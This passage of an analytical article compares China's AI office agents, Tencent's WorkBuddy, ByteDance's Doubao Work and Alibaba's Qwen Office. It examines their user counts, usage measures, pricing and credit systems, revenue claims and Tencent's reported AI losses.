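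Li Yingtao, the consultant, told 李梦冉 in July that Tencent would probably stay first for a while, and that Alibaba could overtake it in the second half of the year once it had integrated its products. He was right by QuestMobile's count. But he expected better models to help Qwen Office, and the October figures suggest DingTalk mattered more.

### Are there really 193 million users?

QuestMobile says the whole AI office market had 193 million monthly users in October, 84.4% more than in July. 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) gives 142 million for September. From January to July, the number stayed between 102 and 107 million.

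Most of the roughly 102 million people QuestMobile counted can't have been using office agents. It put WorkBuddy, the leader, at only about 4.3 million users in June, when Qwen Office and Doubao Work didn't exist yet. Its category must include older office software with AI features, such as tools that tidy up a document or transcribe a meeting. Xsignal evidently used a much narrower definition for its August total of 21.15 million.

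The growth since July seems to come from the new agents. The market gained about 88 million users, and the top three products had a combined 102.6 million in October, most of whom had joined since July. Some of them may have moved from an older AI feature in DingTalk or Feishu to the agent that replaced it.

QuestMobile also seems to count people twice if they use two devices. It reports 82.3 million users on computers and a little over 110 million on phones, which add up to almost exactly 193 million. The number of different people is therefore between about 110 million and 193 million.

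The same may be true of the figures for each product, since QuestMobile describes them as totals across devices too. This would favor any agent that people use on both a phone and a computer, which all three companies now encourage.

### Daily users

In November, two of the three companies published daily user counts. Tencent said WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users, according to 钛媒体. ByteDance claimed more than 8 million for Doubao Work (吕, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*, 2026).

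Dividing daily users by monthly users gives a rough idea of how often people come back. Using QuestMobile's October figures:

WorkBuddy: 10 ÷ 36.67 ≈ 27%

Doubao Work: 8 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 42%

If these ratios were right, the average WorkBuddy user would open it on about eight days a month and the average Doubao Work user on 12 or 13. That would be impressive for a product less than three months old and would mean that Doubao Work's users were more loyal than WorkBuddy's.

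But the daily figures are from November and the monthly ones from October, which favors the faster-growing product when comparing ratios of daily to monthly users. Doubao Work's monthly users more than doubled between September and October. If they grew another 52%, to about 29 million, by the time of ByteDance's announcement, Doubao Work's ratio would also fall to 27%.

The numbers also come from different sources. A company can choose its best day and decide whether users count as active when they open the program or only when they give the agent a task. If QuestMobile counts a person once on each device and the companies don't, the true ratios are higher for both products. Office software also has far fewer users at weekends, so a weekday figure can differ a lot from an average over the whole month.

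Qwen Office has no comparable figure. 吕's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026) compares all three companies' numbers but gives daily users only for WorkBuddy and Doubao Work. Qwen Office would match WorkBuddy's 10 million if 21% of its October users opened it on a given day. That is possible, since both rivals have a higher share. But Qwen Office could be well behind if most of its users only occasionally ask it something in DingTalk.

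### How much do people use them?

User counts alone can be misleading. In Xsignal's August figures, Baidu Dazi had nearly 70% as many users as WorkBuddy, but they spent an average of only 2.5 minutes on it that month. Multiplying users by average minutes gives about 230 million minutes for WorkBuddy, 131 million for Coze, 36 million for 讯飞听见, 20 million for Baidu Dazi and 11 million for Qwen Office. Baidu Dazi therefore ranked second by users but fourth by total time. Coze was losing users, but those who stayed spent more time on it, on average, than WorkBuddy's users spent on WorkBuddy.

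Minutes of use are hard to interpret for an agent, though, because if it works well, someone can spend 30 seconds asking for a report and then do something else for an hour. A low number may mean that the agent needs little supervision, or that people tried it once and left. How often people open the product helps to distinguish the two. Baidu Dazi's users opened it fewer than five times in August, while WorkBuddy's opened it nearly 20 times, so Baidu Dazi's low minutes probably don't mean that it needs unusually little supervision. Qwen Office's users opened it only about five times, but many of them had joined during the month and had less time to use it.

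QuestMobile's figures for the whole market show a similar difference between devices. In October, people used AI office products about 1.76 billion times on computers and 1.08 billion times on phones, an average of 21 uses per computer user and about ten per phone user. Monthly user counts don't reflect this difference, because they count someone who taps a notification on a phone the same as someone who builds a spreadsheet on a computer.

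Use per person has grown as well. Between January and October, the number of phone users rose by 151% and their total uses by 335%, so uses per person rose by about 73%. On computers, uses per person roughly doubled. This is some of the best evidence that the market's growth isn't only due to curiosity, since many people trying a product once would have pulled the average down.

Tencent prefers to talk about WorkBuddy's token use, which is more than 100 trillion a day, or about 10 million for each daily user. The reports people get back are much shorter than that, since even a long novel is only a few hundred thousand tokens. An agent may resend the earlier conversation and files to the model at each step, and 王雪然 attributes 95% of token use to this repetition. The remaining 5% would still be about 500,000 tokens per person per day.

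Token use is good evidence that people give WorkBuddy long jobs, but it is a bad way to rank products by popularity, because an agent that stored its files more efficiently could do the same work with far fewer tokens. ByteDance and Alibaba also haven't given comparable figures for their office agents.

Surveying users directly avoids some of these problems. 吕 reports that Analysys questioned 1,200 users of office agents and found that 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months, more than had used Qwen Office or Doubao Work. Among people who named WorkBuddy as their main product, 92% used it frequently, compared with 88% of those who named Qwen Office.

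The four-point difference means very little, because chance alone could produce it if 400 people had named WorkBuddy and 250 Qwen Office. People also tend to call a product their main one because they use it often, so a high percentage is almost guaranteed. The 55% figure is more useful because it suggests that WorkBuddy had reached the most people who knowingly use an office agent. Qwen Office could still have more users in total if some of them think they are just using DingTalk.

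Zhang Yi, chief analyst at iiMedia, told 李梦冉 that office agents should be measured differently from chatbots, for example by how many tasks they complete and how good the results are. Those measures would be better than any of these figures, but no one has published them for the three products.

### The rankings side by side

| Source | Date | Measure | Scope | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysys, reported by 李梦冉 | June | Visits | 17 agents on computers, including coding tools | WorkBuddy, 20.97 million |
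| Xsignal, reported by 杜 and 罗 | August | Monthly users | AI office apps, narrowly defined | WorkBuddy, 11.37 million |
| QuestMobile, reported by 李梦冉 | September | Monthly users | Office agents, apparently without most use inside DingTalk | WorkBuddy, 32.35 million |
| QuestMobile, reported by 界面 | October | Monthly users | All devices, including use inside DingTalk | Qwen Office, 46.71 million |
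| Tencent and ByteDance, reported by 吕 | November | Daily users | The companies' own counts, with none for Qwen Office | WorkBuddy, over 10 million |
| Analysys survey, reported by 吕 | Published in November | Used in the past three months | 1,200 users of office agents | WorkBuddy, 55% |

### Doubao Work's rise

Doubao Work ranked fifth in September, its first full month, and third in October, overtaking Baidu Dazi. By ByteDance's count, it had more than 8 million daily users within three months of its launch. Even if ByteDance defines a daily user generously, that is too many to be explained by people who tried it only once.

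The figures don't show where these users came from. Some may have become Doubao Work users only because ByteDance rebranded a product they already used, either Doubao's enterprise edition or Aily's assistant in Feishu. There is also no sign that Doubao Work took users from Tencent's WorkBuddy, which gained more than four million users in the month when Doubao Work grew fastest.

It is also too early to tell how many users will stay with Doubao Work. The first month was free, so some of October's users had not yet had to decide whether to pay. The share of September's new users who were still active in December would be a much better measure of retention than another monthly total.

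## What do the products charge, and do they make money?

All three products are free to start with, but heavy users pay. Tencent said that by November customers were paying for WorkBuddy at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and ByteDance said business customers were paying more than 2 billion yuan a year for Doubao Work. Those sums are large for such new products, but small next to what Tencent loses on its new AI products as a group. ByteDance and Alibaba have not published enough to show whether their agents make a profit.

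### Prices and free allowances

WorkBuddy has the clearest prices, at least abroad. WorkBuddy's *Pricing* lists the plans for the international version as of August. The free plan includes 100 credits a month. Pro costs $10 a month or $96 a year and includes 2,000 credits. Team costs $40 a month per member, with 1,000 credits per member in a shared pool, and adds an administrator's console and a single bill. Customers in China may pay different prices, but 菠萝 describes the same combination of membership and credits there.

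WorkBuddy's price list still reflects its origins as a coding tool. Free users get 5,000 automatic code completions a month, a feature few sales managers need. Tencent Cloud's *Price details* lists the same personal plans for CodeBuddy.

New users get another 250 credits, valid for 14 days, according to WorkBuddy's *Subscription Policy*, and can try Pro for seven days. In August a temporary offer also gave free users 30 credits, and Pro users 50, for each day they sent the agent a request. A free user who did this on 22 working days would collect 660 credits, more than six times the normal monthly allowance. The offer gives people a reason to open WorkBuddy every day, so if Tencent runs a similar one in China, some of WorkBuddy's 10 million daily users may be using it partly for the credits.

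Doubao Work's free month was still available to new users in November, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026). Simple, small tasks also stayed free.

The price after that month is less clear, because ByteDance did not announce one at the launch. The nearest guide is Doubao's professional version, which had a mode for office tasks two months before Doubao Work existed. *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* (龙玥, 2026) lists its June prices as 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. The 200 yuan plan has four times the allowance of the 68 yuan plan, and the 500 yuan plan has ten times. Both plans therefore cost 50 yuan for the amount of use that costs 68 yuan on the cheapest plan.

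Doubao's annual plans cost 688, 2,048 or 5,088 yuan, about 15% less than paying monthly, according to DoNews' *深夜哄你开心的豆包，也要“向钱看齐”了* (2026). Students could get the cheapest plan for 38 yuan a month. 新京报's *豆包专业版上线* (2026) reports that free users could also try office tasks, within limits and with a weaker model.

Prices for Qwen Office are the hardest to establish. Its predecessor, QoderWork, switched to credit-based pricing on 20 May, and according to Alibaba Cloud's *Billing*, existing customers kept their old price until their contracts ended. Under the *Billing Description*, a company buys a monthly licence for each person and can add shared prepaid credit packs. It can also pay afterwards for automated jobs that run under a service account. Qwen Office may well have inherited this system along with QoderWork's technology, but accounts and allowances did not fully carry over between the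 two products.

| | Personal price | Business price | Free use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy, international version, August | $10 a month or $96 a year | $40 per person a month | 100 credits a month, 250 more for new users, 7-day Pro trial | WorkBuddy |
| Doubao Work, November | None announced at launch; Doubao's professional version cost 68 to 500 yuan a month in June | Team and enterprise subscriptions, with outside models charged in "AI points" | 30 days for new users; small tasks | 龙玥; 每日经济新闻; 凤凰网科技 |
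| Qwen Office, by September | Unclear | Unclear; QoderWork used monthly licences and credit packs | 2,000 credits for new users | 王雪然; Alibaba Cloud |

### How far an allowance goes

Subscribers can't easily tell from the monthly price how much work the agent will do, because some models use up the allowance much faster than others. Since 12 November, Doubao Work has shown a multiplier next to each model. A job that uses 10 units of the allowance at a multiplier of 1 would use 20 at a multiplier of 2.

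ByteDance temporarily lowered the multipliers for its own Doubao 2.1 Lite and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 凤凰网科技 reports. It also introduced discounts at set times on working days and holidays, presumably to move some jobs to hours when its chips are less busy. Companies that use outside models spend the AI points already in their accounts.

WorkBuddy's price list and Tencent's own figures show how much the choice of model can matter. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that in Tencent's internal tests, a task on its small model Hy4 Flash cost a twentieth of the same task on Hy4. Suppose that credits follow these costs, and that a typical task for Meng, the invented sales manager, takes 40 credits on Hy4 and two on Hy4 Flash. Meng has the $10 Pro plan with 2,000 credits and gives WorkBuddy 60 tasks a month. Using Hy4 for everything, she needs:

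60 × 40 = 2,400 credits

She is 400 short and has to buy an extra pack, which costs $15 for 500 credits, so her bill rises from $10 to $25. But if she gives just 11 of the easier tasks to Hy4 Flash, she stays within her plan:

(49 × 40) + (11 × 2) = 1,982 credits

Meng pays half a cent per credit in her plan and three cents per credit in a pack of extra credits, so a task that normally costs 20 cents costs $1.20 once her plan's credits run out. Credits she doesn't use within a month expire.

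She also risks few credits by trying the small model first. If Hy4 Flash fails and she repeats the job on Hy4, she uses 42 credits instead of 40. The bigger risks are losing time checking a failed attempt and missing a mistake in it.

For companies, by contrast, credits are cheaper in packs than through seats. A Team seat costs four cents per credit, while a pack of 2,000 credits costs $40, or two cents per credit, and lasts six months. A company with a few very heavy users would therefore spend less by buying packs for them than by adding seats.

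Users often reach their usage limits. When Tencent added Hy4 to WorkBuddy in early November, many users reached theirs on the first day, and Tencent expanded capacity tenfold. This suggests strong demand for the better model, though people also like to try new models on release day.

### The announcements of 18 November

Tencent published its third-quarter results on the afternoon of 18 November. They included WorkBuddy's daily user count but not its revenue, which Tencent had never disclosed. At 19:57, three minutes before Tencent's call with investors, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work's annualised revenue from business customers exceeded 2 billion yuan. Huxiu (虎嗅网) saw the timing as an obvious attempt to draw attention away from Tencent.

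Tencent then gave its own figure on the call, saying that WorkBuddy's revenue over the previous seven days annualized to more than $500 million. That was more than twice the revenue of the seven-year-old Tencent Meeting, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* (2026).

Dividing by 52 gives the revenue Tencent actually had in that week:

$500 million ÷ 52 ≈ $9.6 million

吕 converts this to about 64.55 million yuan. At the same exchange rate, WorkBuddy's annualised revenue is about 3.36 billion yuan and Doubao Work's is about $298 million. WorkBuddy's figure appears two-thirds higher, but the two figures measure different things.

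ByteDance counted only business customers, while Tencent's total for WorkBuddy presumably includes the many individuals who pay for it themselves. Adding Doubao Work's individual subscribers would narrow the gap, though nobody outside ByteDance knows by how much.

Tencent and ByteDance may also have based their annual figures on different periods. Tencent used one week, and ByteDance didn't say what period it used. 吕 notes that a month is normally the shortest reasonable basis for an annual figure, and that a quarter is steadier. Tencent's week was also unusual, because Hy4 was two weeks old and Hy4 Flash, released on the Monday before the call, set a record for first-day use of a Tencent model. Tencent's revenue was clearly growing fast, so a short period also gives a higher annual figure than a long one.

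Extra credits also complicate the annualised figure, because people buy them when they need them and may never buy them again. WorkBuddy's largest Team pack costs $4,000 and lasts six months. If Tencent counted the whole price in the week of the sale, that purchase would add $208,000 to the annualised figure, although a customer who bought a new pack every six months would pay $8,000 a year. Tencent may well avoid this by spreading the revenue over the life of the pack, but it did not explain its method.

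ByteDance calls its figure "recurring" revenue, which suggests that it comes from subscriptions and should be steadier. But some of it may come from products that customers had bought before August. Feishu had more than 3 billion yuan of annualised revenue in 2025, and 吕 says its customers were an important reason for Doubao Work's result. ByteDance also turned Doubao's enterprise edition into Doubao Work, and Feishu's salespeople had been giving discounts to customers who bought AI. If a company pays one price for Feishu and an agent, ByteDance has to decide how much of that price to count as Doubao Work revenue.

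Both announcements are still good evidence that people are paying. Tencent also said that WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, a comparison that doesn't depend on one good week. But the second quarter was easy to beat, because the business version didn't go on sale until 5 June.

### Revenue against cost

Of the three companies, only Tencent publishes a figure for how its new AI products affect its profits. It reports its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out items such as share awards to staff, both with and without the new AI products.

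| 2026 | Adjusted operating profit, billion yuan | Without new AI products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 75.6 | 84.4 | 8.8 |
| Second quarter | 75.6 | About 86 | About 10 |
| Third quarter | 68.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 |

The first-quarter figures come from Yicai Global and the others from Tencent's third-quarter results. Tencent says the 83.3 billion yuan was 3% below the second-quarter figure, which would therefore be about 86 billion yuan.

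The difference is a net loss, because Tencent excludes both the products' revenue and their costs. That loss grew by 73% between the first and third quarters, while WorkBuddy's revenue multiplied. At November's rate, WorkBuddy would bring in about 840 million yuan a quarter. Another 840 million, at no extra cost, would reduce the third-quarter loss by only 5.5%.

But this loss covers several products, and WorkBuddy's share is unknown. In the third quarter, the products were mainly the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant that Tencent is testing inside WeChat. The first-quarter list had QClaw instead of Xiaowei, so the two totals don't cover quite the same products. WorkBuddy could be profitable while the models and the chatbot lose money, or it could lose money on every busy user.

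Tencent appears to spend much more on building AI than on advertising it. Sales and marketing expenses rose by about 0.7 billion yuan from a year earlier, mainly to promote AI products including WorkBuddy. General and administrative expenses, which include research, rose by 9.8 billion yuan. Tencent attributes most of that increase to improving its Hy models and developing AI features for WeChat and its other products. Some of this research benefits WorkBuddy as well as the rest of the company.

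Tencent earns at most about 0.09 yuan per million tokens from WorkBuddy. This is a rough estimate, based on revenue of about 9.2 million yuan a day and use of more than 100 trillion tokens a day. The figure is low partly because some users pay nothing. Much of the text is also repeated from one step to the next, and repeated text can be cheaper to process than new text. To make money on the computing alone, Tencent would need to keep its average cost per million tokens below 0.09 yuan, and it has not said what that cost is. Some of the revenue also goes to other companies, since Tencent's president, Martin Lau, says WorkBuddy has become the largest buyer of almost all of China's open-source models.

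Tencent's capital spending, much of it on computers and data centres, reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Investors had expected 55.4 billion, and the shares fell about 6% the next day, 虎嗅网 reports. Most of the spending isn't in the 15.2 billion yuan and will add to costs later, because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it uses it. Not all of it is for WorkBuddy. Tencent also rents out computing power, and its cloud revenue grew by 35%.

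Lau compares the spending to building a factory. According to 广州日报's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026), Lau expects equipment to be expensive in 2026 and 2027 and much cheaper by 2028, while better software gets more tokens out of the same machines. This is plausible, since the cost of running models has fallen quickly. But cheaper computing also helps Tencent's competitors, who may use it to cut prices.

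ByteDance is a private company and publishes no similar accounts. 龙玥 cites an estimate from the broker Guolian Minsheng that a day of free service on the Doubao chatbot costs between 132 and 240 million yuan, even with its cheapest model. That is well above LatePost's estimate of tens of millions. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan a year is about 5.5 million yuan a day, which would cover only 2% to 4% of the broker's estimate, even before subtracting the cost of serving office customers.

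Alibaba has given investors the least financial information about its product. In its August results, it described Qwen Office as its flagship productivity agent, but 吕, who compares all three products after the November announcements, gives no revenue figure for it. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has set a target of more than $100 billion a year from cloud and AI within five years. That target covers far more than office software, so Alibaba could come close to it even if Qwen Office earned almost nothing.

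### Will Chinese companies pay?

Zhang Fa'en, a scientist at AInnovation, doubts that Chinese firms are used to paying for software subscriptions. Zhang contrasts them with US companies, which already use a great deal of paid software, so an agent can take over the work of operating it. In China, an agent saves money only after it is built into a particular business process, which requires industry knowledge, good security and a lot of adaptation.

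Free alternatives make it harder to charge individuals. 菠萝 points out that the most popular uses of office agents, such as making slides and analysing tables, are jobs that free tools like WPS have handled for years. Doubao cost 68 yuan a month, while Kimi's cheapest plan cost 49 yuan, and in June DoNews doubted that an ordinary office worker would pay the difference for results 10% or 20% better. The chatbots Qwen and Yuanbao were free. But Doubao was half the price of ChatGPT Plus, and Morgan Stanley thought ByteDance was aiming at professionals rather than all of its 300 million users.

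菠萝 also cites a KPMG survey of 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries, which found that 88% of companies had begun putting agents into their systems but only 24% had seen a return in several uses of AI. 菠萝's article describes the 24% as the share making a profit, which is too gloomy because that figure leaves out companies with only one very successful use. The survey isn't specific to China, but it still gives managers a good reason to ask for a trial before signing a contract.

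Lau thinks subscriptions are the wrong model. WorkBuddy attracts people with a free plan, and those who want more buy tokens as they need them. One user spends 40,000 yuan a month. Lau compares this with online games in China, where piracy made it hard to sell copies. Connecting games to a server solved the piracy problem, and selling items inside them brought in much more money because keen players could spend as much as they liked.

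Charging by use might work because some users will pay far more than others. Suppose that of 100 users, 90 would pay nothing, nine would pay up to 100 yuan a month and one would pay up to 5,000. A 100-yuan subscription would bring in 1,000 yuan a month from ten customers. Charging by use could bring in 5,900 yuan from the same ten, and the other 90 could stay on the free plan until they need more.

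WorkBuddy's revenue may already depend on customers like this one. Its annualised revenue of $500 million works out to about 28 yuan a month for each of its 10 million daily users. The customer who spends 40,000 yuan a month brings in as much as about 1,400 average users, and 7,000 such customers would account for all of the revenue. Tencent hasn't said how many there are. If there are only a few hundred, losing some of them would barely affect revenue.

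The comparison with games is imperfect because a virtual sword costs almost nothing to copy, while a customer who buys 400 times as many tokens costs far more to serve. Charging by use at least protects Tencent from the problem OpenAI had with its $200 subscription, which Sam Altman said was losing money.

Cheaper models could also hurt revenue. Hy4 Flash costs a twentieth as much as Hy4, so a customer who switches completely has to use it 20 times as much to spend the same. Lau sees the small model as a way to attract people who will later move up to the stronger one. Some will, but others will find the cheap model good enough for tasks such as sorting receipts.

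Companies have their own reasons to be wary of paying by use. When an agent makes a mistake and starts again, it uses more tokens, and the customer pays for them. The bill is also hard to predict, which makes it harder to budget for than a subscription.

吕 cites an iiMedia report that found individuals still account for most use of office agents in China, but business use is growing. About half of paying companies have a basic subscription and pay extra when they exceed its allowance. Spending limits make the extra charges easier to accept, and Alibaba's billing rules for QoderWork already let a company set limits for each person or group that shares its credits.
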